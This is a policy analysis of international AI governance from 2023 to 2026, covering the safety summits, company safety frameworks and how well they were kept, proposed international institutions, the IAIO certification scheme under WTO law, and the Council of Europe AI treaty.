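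Cihon and colleagues warned of a trade-off between broad participation and deep commitments, and the four summits loosely fit that pattern. Seoul produced the most specific government texts and had the fewest signatories at leaders' level, while New Delhi won the widest endorsement for some of the vaguest promises. Bletchley fits less well, since China signed its fairly pointed text about catastrophic risk, perhaps because nobody had yet asked the signatories to act on that risk.

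### The report and the network

The summits did leave behind three things that lasted: a scientific report, a network of government institutes and a set of company promises.

Governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, and governments are free to ignore it. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their "intention" to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate".

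Its influence is therefore difficult to measure. Participants in a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised in 2026 saw different international forums converging on the same risks, partly because of this report and the one from the UN's new scientific panel. This is encouraging, but Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and two reports on the same literature led by the same person would tend to agree. A shared account of the evidence is still worth having, because governments that disagree about what a model can do will struggle to agree on a rule for it.

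The network began with the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which the same leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to link their safety institutes. These are public bodies, most of them new at the time, that test advanced models and study how to test them better. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They have since run joint tests, partly to check whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model.

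Governments then began dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. In February 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute and refocused it on crime and national security. In June the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026, when the G7 digital ministers mentioned it, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ministers wanted its members to join discussions on making risk assessments comparable, "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI".

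Some of this is only relabelling, since measurement was always most of the network's work and the British institute still studies severe risks. The technical name may also have helped keep the US in the network. But the new purpose is narrower. The founders hoped to advance the science of safety, while ministers now treat common measurement at least partly as a way to get more people to use AI. The network had no power under either name to make a developer hand over a model or to stop a release. It could help an international inspectorate if governments ever created one.

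### The promises companies made at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was also among them, although the Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul declarations.

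Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds. This last promise is strong for a voluntary text, and no government had asked for anything like it in law. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, which weakens the promise.

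### Grading the governments

The G7 Research Group has reported every year since 1996 on how well G7 members keep their summit promises. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers the year after Kananaskis. Analysts picked 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and searched public documents and news reports for what each of the seven countries and the EU had done by 1 June 2026. They gave +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They averaged the scores and converted the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent, 0 as 50 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent.

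Two of the 20 commitments concerned AI. On helping small firms adopt it, six members scored +1 while Japan and the US scored 0, for partial compliance, giving an average of 0.75, or 88 per cent. The average was the same on using AI in energy systems and supply chains, where Japan and the UK scored 0. The average for all 20 commitments was 80 per cent. Earlier digital commitments scored 94 per cent for 2024, but the group's summit guide, *G7 France*, puts the long-run average for digital commitments at 74 per cent, slightly below the G7's overall average of 78.

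The 88 per cent score is weaker evidence that soft law works than it appears. A promise earns 50 per cent even if every government has only started on it. The method records what governments did after the summit, but cannot show whether the summit caused it. In the two AI commitments, governments promised to subsidise or use a technology they were already keen on, but not to restrain companies or themselves.

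The lowest score in the report, 31 per cent, went to a promise to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including minimum criteria that markets would have to meet. This was among the few commitments to jointly produce something specific that would set a common standard. One case proves little, but the low score is what one would expect if G7 members mostly keep the promises that match what they already wanted to do.

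### Grading the companies

The White House obtained a set of voluntary commitments in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. These pledges were American, but they cover much the same ground as the Hiroshima code, and researchers have had longer to study them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators worded directly from the pledges. They then searched the material each firm had published by the end of 2024, scoring the firm 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence and 0 if they did not.

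The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had had only five months. Firms did worst on the security of their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That last result shows the limits of the method. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how, and it would score zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the pledge on public reporting. The low scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, and the main finding may be that the White House asked for promises without a way to check whether firms kept them.

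Twelve companies passed the simplest test of the Seoul commitments by publishing a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists six signatories that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of the six are Chinese, so the commitments' reach into China was mostly nominal.

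Stelling and colleagues at the French safety organisation SaferAI then graded the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving vague language ("we may consider") a lower score than a firm promise. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, the lowest. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard.

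All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, which was central to their Seoul promises. Most kept discretion over major decisions such as whether to pause development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Some had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification.

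These scores grade documents rather than behaviour, so a careless company with a well-written document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual summary of test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them. Rankings also depend heavily on the grader's criteria. Meta scored 21 per cent here and Google DeepMind 20, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading had closed, so its score applies to an older version.

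Outsiders with access to a company could judge its compliance better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer could turn each commitment into specific controls and check whether the company follows them, much as financial auditors do. The commitments as written leave too much open to interpretation to be graded directly. However, companies would have to agree to these reviews, because the Seoul commitments give no one a right of access.

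### Do voluntary promises turn into law?

People who defend communiqués and pledges argue that a summit puts a subject on the agenda and gives lawmakers something to build on. They do not usually claim that everybody complies. Bengio made a version of this case at Seoul. In Tech Monitor he called the company commitments an important step towards an international regime, but one that "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Csernatoni, who criticises the summits, agrees that voluntary commitments are useful in the early stages of regulating a technology, but complains that they have not led to binding international agreements.

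The safety frameworks allow a fairly direct test of the summit promises, because they can be traced from company policy into law. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Five months later, at Seoul, governments persuaded a much larger group of companies to promise one, and most of the twelve existing frameworks date from after the summit. The EU then wrote frameworks into the code of practice that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can use to show compliance with the AI Act. California went further with SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

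The defenders have a real case, because within about two years courts could punish companies for ignoring what they had volunteered to do in 2023. It is less clear how much of this the Seoul summit caused. Lawmakers could have copied Anthropic and OpenAI directly, and might well have done so. The summit probably helped by making frameworks look normal, since a company can't easily call a rule impractical after publicly promising to do the same thing.

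California's law also shares a weakness with the earlier promises. It fines a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, which must be especially true where the company has written "as appropriate".

Other promises produced little or nothing. Ministers hoped to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit but never did. The Hiroshima code was meant to serve until governments developed something more enduring, but three years later the G7's main addition to it is an improved questionnaire. Safety frameworks seem to have fared better because companies had already written some and lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento were ready to use them. Those lawmakers can bind developers that do business in their markets, but a signatory such as Zhipu AI, if it stayed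 out of both, could continue to ignore its Seoul promises without breaking any law based on them.

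## 2023 to 2024: proposals modelled on existing international institutions

While governments collected voluntary promises, researchers and companies proposed institutions with more power. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee work on superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea soon afterwards. Others proposed copying the bodies for climate science, aviation or money laundering. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function.

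*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four bodies that together would cover most of these functions. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would have to oversee.

| Function | Existing models | What Ho and colleagues proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
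| Building political agreement | OECD, G7, G20 | No new body |
| Coordinating regulation | WTO, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcing limits | IAEA | The same organisation, if states agreed to monitoring |
| Responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | No new body |
| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
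| Sharing benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Coordinating regulation and enforcing limits are the functions closest to the WTO's work. The others could support a binding regime, for instance by establishing what the risks are, but could not replace one.

### Assessing the science

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate the experts, and a recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries, who drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then approve the key documents line by line, but any changes must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. This is slow, but a government that has approved every sentence can't easily dispute the findings later. The panel also avoids recommending policies.

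A Commission on Frontier AI would do the same for advanced AI, but with much less research and data to draw on. According to one critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI, almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. Research on the risks of advanced AI, by contrast, was still thin in 2023. Climate scientists also have rich public data, while AI companies decide which outsiders may study their systems. Without an established discipline behind them, government-nominated experts would find it harder to resist political pressure.

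Ho and colleagues doubted their own proposal because of these problems. They thought a commission with broad political representation might fail to reach a consensus, and that less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change. Bengio, one of the co-authors, later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which is closer to the less formal model.

### Inspection and the nuclear bargain

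Under the IAEA system, states without nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power and medicine, and in return they let inspectors check that they are not building weapons. The agency has comprehensive agreements of this kind with 182 states, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body that Guterres had convened. The agency cannot punish violations itself and instead refers them to the UN Security Council, where the US, China, Russia, France and the UK each have a veto.

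OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Inspectors would probably need to track compute, the computing power used to train and run models, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks uranium. Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once.

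The advisory body was unconvinced by the comparison, arguing that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons will probably be neither. This objection is stronger for using AI than for building it, because a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. But training a model of a given capability will become easier to hide as it gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and an inspector who watched only the largest data centres would miss it.

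A more serious difficulty is that an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the US and China, which have the leading developers and can both veto action in the Security Council. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare, as Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The nuclear powers agreed on this because they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The US and China would each also worry about losing trade secrets to the other through the inspectors. That fear has precedents, since some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

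The IAEA also took forty years to become the agency its admirers want to copy, which is a long time given how fast AI changes. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, became central to non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained its strongest inspection powers in 1997.

The bargain may be the most useful part to borrow, because it gives states a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggested that their Frontier AI Collaborative could buy or develop advanced systems and offer access to countries that accepted common rules. They warned that a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help an attacker, and that many poor countries lack the infrastructure and trained people to use one. Another problem is that the offer would matter least to the US and China, which already have advanced AI.

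### Aviation audits and money-laundering lists

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation, audits national regulators (not individual airlines) and publishes how well each country complies. It cannot ground a plane, so its members enforce the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of those that fall short. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards. A country that neglects aviation safety therefore risks losing its routes to some of the world's largest markets.

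ICAO also helps countries to comply. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US went there to train local staff. Trager and colleagues credit the system with a good record. There were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, when there were thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must explain a large part of that improvement, so the figures are only weak evidence that ICAO works.

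Aviation is easier to regulate than AI, partly because the technology is well established. Regulators can also readily separate civilian aircraft from military ones, as the United Nations report notes, whereas the same AI model can serve both purposes. Plane crashes alert aviation regulators to their failures, but a dangerous AI model might show no sign of trouble until someone misused it.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and works from 40 non-binding recommendations. Its members review each other's laws, then judge how well those laws work in practice against 11 outcomes. Countries with weak controls go on a "grey" or "black" list, which carries no fine but damages their reputation with foreign banks and investors. Many states that are not full members also follow the recommendations. The share of countries in compliance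 rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Nobody knows how much this reduced money laundering, because the crime is hard to measure.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) appeals as a model for AI because it shows that non-binding rules can be demanding. The G7, which founded FATF, also initiated the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which nobody checks the companies' answers. FATF-style reviewers would check them and name the countries that failed. Naming would probably work well against a small country that hosted an unregulated data centre, but it would have less effect on the US or China, whose AI products other countries want to buy.

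### A CERN for AI

CERN pools money, equipment and physicists from many countries to do research that none of them would pay for alone. Proposals for an AI version vary widely in ambition. The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to companies' models to work on making AI safer. LAION, an open-source AI group, wanted a public supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Under the most drastic plan, Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and training runs above a set amount of compute would be banned everywhere else.

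Particle physics has few military or commercial secrets, so CERN can publish nearly everything. A joint AI laboratory would have to guard its models against theft, and companies might refuse to share theirs. Ho and colleagues also worried that a joint project would take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they may be needed more. Other critics doubt that AI safety is a single problem that a big project could solve.

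A research body of this kind would make no rules, except in Miotti's version, which would regulate through a ban. Enforcing the ban would require its own inspectors and penalties. This would be the hardest part of the project, and calling the project a CERN obscures it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues worked out in detail how ICAO's method might apply to AI. Their proposed International AI Organization has the same initials as the IAIO that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018, but would be much stronger. They limited it to civilian AI, reasoning that private companies were doing most of the advanced work and that arms control would take longer.

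The IAIO would set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulation met them, and certify the countries that passed. To qualify, a country might have to require three kinds of licence:

- For each frontier model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The developer would tell its regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training method, and someone would assess the model's risks.
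- For companies that train such models, which would have to show that their security was good and that they had followed the rules before.
- For data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. They would account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

National regulators would deal with the companies, so an American developer would show its secrets to American officials and not to an international inspector. Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them. Using national regulators avoids one of the main objections to an IAEA for AI, but governments would have to trust the IAIO to notice when another government is lenient with its own companies. The FAA runs its own checks on foreign regulators alongside ICAO's, and governments would probably want to run their own checks on foreign AI regulators as well.

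Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import AI products, and goods whose supply chains included AI, from countries without a certificate. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

### Two members and an outsider

Suppose countries A and B belong to the IAIO and country C does not. C's AI companies earn $3 billion a year in profit from customers in A and $2 billion from customers in B. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost C $2.5 billion a year.

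If A and B both shut out C's products, C loses $5 billion by staying outside and would do better to join. If only B shuts them out, C loses $2 billion, which is less than the cost of joining, so it stays out. B then loses access to C's products without getting C to join.

A has a reason to let this happen if, say, its businesses save $500 million a year by using C's cheaper AI. Under the weaker version of the plan, A can keep buying from C and leave enforcement to B. Under the stronger version, A would lose its certificate for buying from C, and with it the right to sell AI to B. If those sales are worth $4 billion a year, A will enforce the rule.

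International agreements usually suffer because each member hopes another will punish those who break the rules. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, members would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing the rule. They admit that the arrangement could still collapse. If a big market such as A left anyway, B might decide that it could not afford to cut A off, and other members would follow.

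The numbers also depend on C being fairly small. If C were the US or China, it would have a large home market to fall back on, and A and B would lose some of the best AI available or a major supplier of other goods, so they might well prefer to lower the standard. A certification scheme could therefore bring in many countries, but probably only after the US and China, or at least one of them, had agreed to it.

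Customs officers also couldn't tell by looking at a car whether engineers had designed it with C's AI, and people in A can use C's models over the internet. Timber certifiers handle a similar difficulty by tracking wood through every owner from the forest to the shop. Doing this for software would be much harder, and Trager and colleagues accept that export control systems would have to develop further to manage it.

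On paper, the design covers all five functions that the WTO performs for trade: standards, audits, a decision on who complies, a penalty and a reason to join. Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 review of treaties, which Trager's team cites, offers some support for relying on trade. It found that treaties tied to trade or finance were the most likely to have their intended effects. But the WTO lets a member that wins a dispute take back access it had promised the loser, whereas the IAIO's members would take away access that C might already be entitled to under WTO rules.

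### Would trade law allow it?

The most-favoured-nation rule is the first obstacle. If A accepts AI products from B and refuses similar ones from C, it is treating its trading partners unequally, and it would need an exception. Trager and colleagues think that several would do:

- The GATT and its counterpart for services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
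- Both agreements let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests.
- The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade lets countries set safety requirements for products, and favours those that follow international standards. The IAIO would supply such standards.

Whether a measure is "necessary" depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Public safety would surely count as an important aim. Trager's team concedes that the contribution and the alternatives would depend on how the controls were designed, but thinks that controls based on agreed standards would probably pass if they worked. The team also assumes that WTO rules apply to AI products, which is debatable.

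This is the argument one would expect from people who want the scheme to be legal, and it looks stronger for some products than for others. A could plausibly argue that it had to keep out an unlicensed frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It would have more trouble arguing the same about a toaster whose designers had used an AI model from C.

Certifying countries instead of companies creates a further weakness. A developer in C could meet every IAIO standard and still lose its customers in A because C's government had not qualified. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a similar scheme in *US–Shrimp* (1998). It accepted that the US could restrict shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but found that the US had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods in the waters of uncertified countries. The IAIO could reduce this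 risk by letting individual firms in uncertified countries apply for approval, though C's government would then have less reason to join.

Even if C won its case before a WTO panel, A could appeal to the Appellate Body, which now has no members, and keep its restrictions unless both countries had joined the substitute appeal arrangement. This gap in enforcement makes a certification scheme easier to start, but also easier for a large country to use as cover for protectionism.

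Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to begin the process and governments to agree on the structure within six months. Governments met at the Bletchley summit about two months after the paper came out, but they did not agree to any such structure.

### The UN advisory body decides against an agency

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. They served as individuals and did not speak for their governments. Under their terms of reference, they were to consider a new international agency for AI.

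*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, first counted which countries were taking part in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the group drafting the Council of Europe's treaty. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

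The advisory body's count depends on which texts it includes. It covers texts from the G7 and G20, which most countries can't join, but leaves out two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 states had adopted. A count today would also include more countries, because more than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. Even so, the figures show that most governments had no part in writing the texts that the richest countries treat as the basis of AI governance. A country could reasonably object if asked to accept audits under standards that it didn't help write.

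The final report, in September 2024, did not recommend an agency. Consultations had shown that "the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not yet been made, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The advisory body also wanted things that governments could realistically achieve within a year. It recommended seven of them:

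- a scientific panel that would report every year
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to train officials and researchers
- a global fund for AI
- a common framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these proposals would penalise a state for ignoring it. This is a little surprising, because the United Nations report praises ICAO and FATF for ensuring that non-compliance has serious consequences. The advisory body seems to have judged that governments would not pay for such a system in 2024, and it was very likely right.

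The report did not rule out an agency permanently. It said that governments might need one if developers were about to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". The agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states kept their obligations. But the report also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to wait. The IAEA needed decades to acquire its powers. If governments began to design an agency only after someone had built an uncontrollable system, it would be of little help with that system. The scientific panel was supposed to reduce this danger by watching for warning signs, but member states would still decide whether to act on them.

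### The case for many bodies

Klein and Patrick argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution was a mistake from the start. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one field, with no single body in charge. The one for climate change includes a UN framework treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the IPCC, several funds, and coalitions of cities and banks.

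Klein and Patrick give three reasons why this suits AI. Governments need to do several things at once, such as studying the technology, spreading its benefits and limiting its military use, and no single organisation is likely to be good at all of them. Membership can vary with the subject, so the whole world can discuss one problem while a few capable countries handle another. And the participants can start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting for treaties, which Klein and Patrick consider impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* similarly argues for expanding the existing range of institutions rather than consolidating them.

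This forecast proved more accurate than most of the blueprints. By the end of 2024 governments had built no IAEA or ICAO for AI, while the number of forums kept growing. It is more doubtful as advice, for reasons Klein and Patrick acknowledge in their Carnegie Endowment paper. With nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, governments are harder to hold to account, and states can go forum shopping or set up a rival body. Klein and Patrick propose shared principles and wider participation on some issues, but AI already had shared principles, and these had not stopped anyone from choosing a convenient forum.

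The objection to Klein and Patrick's argument is that overlapping bodies let states choose the weakest. Something similar had already happened when the US blocked the expert panel that France and Canada wanted, and governments settled for GPAI. A government under pressure to regulate can now point to its membership in a partnership, its signature on a summit declaration or its support for the OECD principles, none of which obliges it to do much.

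A single body would not necessarily be stricter. Cihon and colleagues found that many of the trade-offs depend on how well it is designed, and powerful states can weaken one institution as easily as several. The two approaches can also be combined, and Trager and colleagues expected that several overlapping regimes might govern AI, with stricter clubs inside a global minimum. The number of bodies matters less than whether states can join a weak one in place of a strong one. In aviation they cannot, because signing declarations does not get a country's airlines into American airports if the FAA finds their home regulator inadequate. The Montreal Protocol also prevented this, because its parties restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. The AI bodies of 2024 had no such rule, so a state could choose the least demanding one without penalty.

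## 2024 to 2026: the Council of Europe treaty on AI

While the UN's advisers were deciding against an agency, the Council of Europe was finishing a treaty. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, that works mainly on human rights. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first general treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications and had one by October 2026.

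The treaty is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Singapore has since suggested the same form for a UN treaty on AI. Theשmain duty of states is to keep everything done with an AI system, from its design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty creates no new human rights. States would have to apply their existing obligations to AI, as the Council of Europe (2024) explains in a report published alongside the treaty.

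### What a state would have to do

Suppose a city uses an AI system to help decide who gets housing benefit. Under the treaty, the national government would have to adopt or maintain measures so that:

- officials assess the risks to people's rights, keep monitoring them and, "where appropriate", test the system before first using it
- the city documents the system and gives the information to the authorities entitled to see it
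- applicants learn enough to contest a decision that the system made or substantially shaped, and can complain to a competent authority

The government would also have to consider whether to ban any uses of AI that it thinks incompatible with human rights or democracy. It would make that judgement itself, because the treaty names no use that every state must ban. UNESCO's Recommendation is more specific and advises against social scoring and mass surveillance.

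Throughout the treaty, states are required to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can meet its obligations through laws it already has. Administrative guidance and other non-binding measures can also count. The drafters wanted this flexibility because legal systems differ and people use AI in so many settings. This is reasonable for a country that already has good laws on privacy and discrimination, but a government could also ratify the treaty and change very little, and other governments would struggle to show that it had broken a rule.

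### The choice over private companies

Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefit system. They have more freedom over other private companies, such as a bank that uses AI to refuse loans. Each government must "address risks and impacts" from these companies, but it can either apply the treaty's main principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change the declaration at any time.

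Neither option lets a government ignore companies altogether, but the Council of Europe accepts that "other appropriate measures" need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation with a voluntary code of conduct like the G7's.

This arrangement came out of a negotiation with unusually wide participation for a European treaty. An expert committee set out possible elements in December 2021, and a successor committee then drafted the text. The Council's members and the EU negotiated with eleven other states, including the US, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, says the negotiation took roughly two years and sees both ambition and compromise in the result.

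The US led an attempt to leave private companies out of the treaty unless a state chose to include them. It had no general federal law on AI, so a promise to regulate companies would probably have needed new legislation. The European Commission resisted because it wanted the treaty to match the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies directly. In December, the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft for the final round of talks, with every provision still open to change. The final text let the EU cover companies fully and let the US avoid doing so, which gave each side most of what it wanted.

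Civil society groups objected strongly, asking negotiators to drop the blanket exemptions for national security and to cover companies and public bodies equally. A biased recruitment system does the same harm to an applicant whether the employer is a ministry or a bank. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator, also criticised the draft, although it had staff in the EU's delegation. It warned in March 2024 that the draft's general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty in different ways.

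Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main duties to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The drafters expected governments that choose the looser option to do more as their regulation of companies develops, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

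Negotiators weakened the treaty's rules on companies partly to keep the US involved. The US signed but has not ratified, so the others accepted weaker rules without yet securing American participation. Cihon and colleagues described this trade-off between breadth and depth in 2020.

### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three exclusions, and they differ in strength.

The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has always kept defence out of the organisation's work. The exclusion therefore reflects a limit on what the Council of Europe could negotiate more than a concession won in the talks.

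A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, though it may choose to. Those activities must still respect international law, including any human rights treaties that bind the state. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. But it gives nobody the power to overrule a government that calls an activity a security matter.

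Research and development is exempt until a system is "made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters intended that once a system is available, it should in principle comply with the treaty, including in how its makers designed it. Governments must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that emerge in research.

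The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. A developer could train a very capable model and keep it in its own laboratory for months, and the treaty's main duties might not apply during that time. The text does not define "available for use", so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a model used only by the developer's own staff. The drafters were not writing a treaty about frontier models, and the text contains no compute threshold, no licensing requirement and no limit on what anyone may build.

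### Reports and disputes

Once the treaty is in force, its parties would meet as a Conference of the Parties, with no fixed timetable. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that, in a format the Conference will decide. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, which parties should consider in good faith.

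The parties would do most of the checking themselves. Each must have at least one body to oversee compliance, with enough independence, expertise and power to do the job. This can be an existing regulator, and the Council of Europe accepts that it may be part of a government body if it is functionally independent. Trager and colleagues also relied on national regulators but wanted an international body to audit them, whereas the Conference would only receive governments' reports about themselves.

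Under the treaty's one-sentence article on disputes, parties that disagree about what the treaty means or how to apply it "shall seek a settlement" through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice. If both agree, they can ask the Conference for help, but it can only advise. If Norway thought that another party had let its police misuse AI, it could ask for talks but could not make the other government appear before a panel. The treaty lacks even the panels that could report on disputes under the old GATT.

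Individuals in Europe can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind all 46 Council of Europe members. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not the AI treaty, but a violation of the Convention can involve AI. In 2023 the Court ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him in Moscow. Russia had by then been expelled from the Council of Europe, which shows how much the Court's authority depends on states remaining members. The US, Canada and Japan have never been subject to the Court, and signing the AI treaty does not change that.

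| Function | What the Framework Convention provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | General duties that bind the parties once the treaty is in force, with room for later agreements | Precise limits on AI systems. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. |
| Monitoring | Reports to the Conference, and oversight bodies in each country | An international body with the power to inspect or to demand evidence |
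| Judging | Negotiation, or another method that both sides choose | A procedure that the accused state cannot block |
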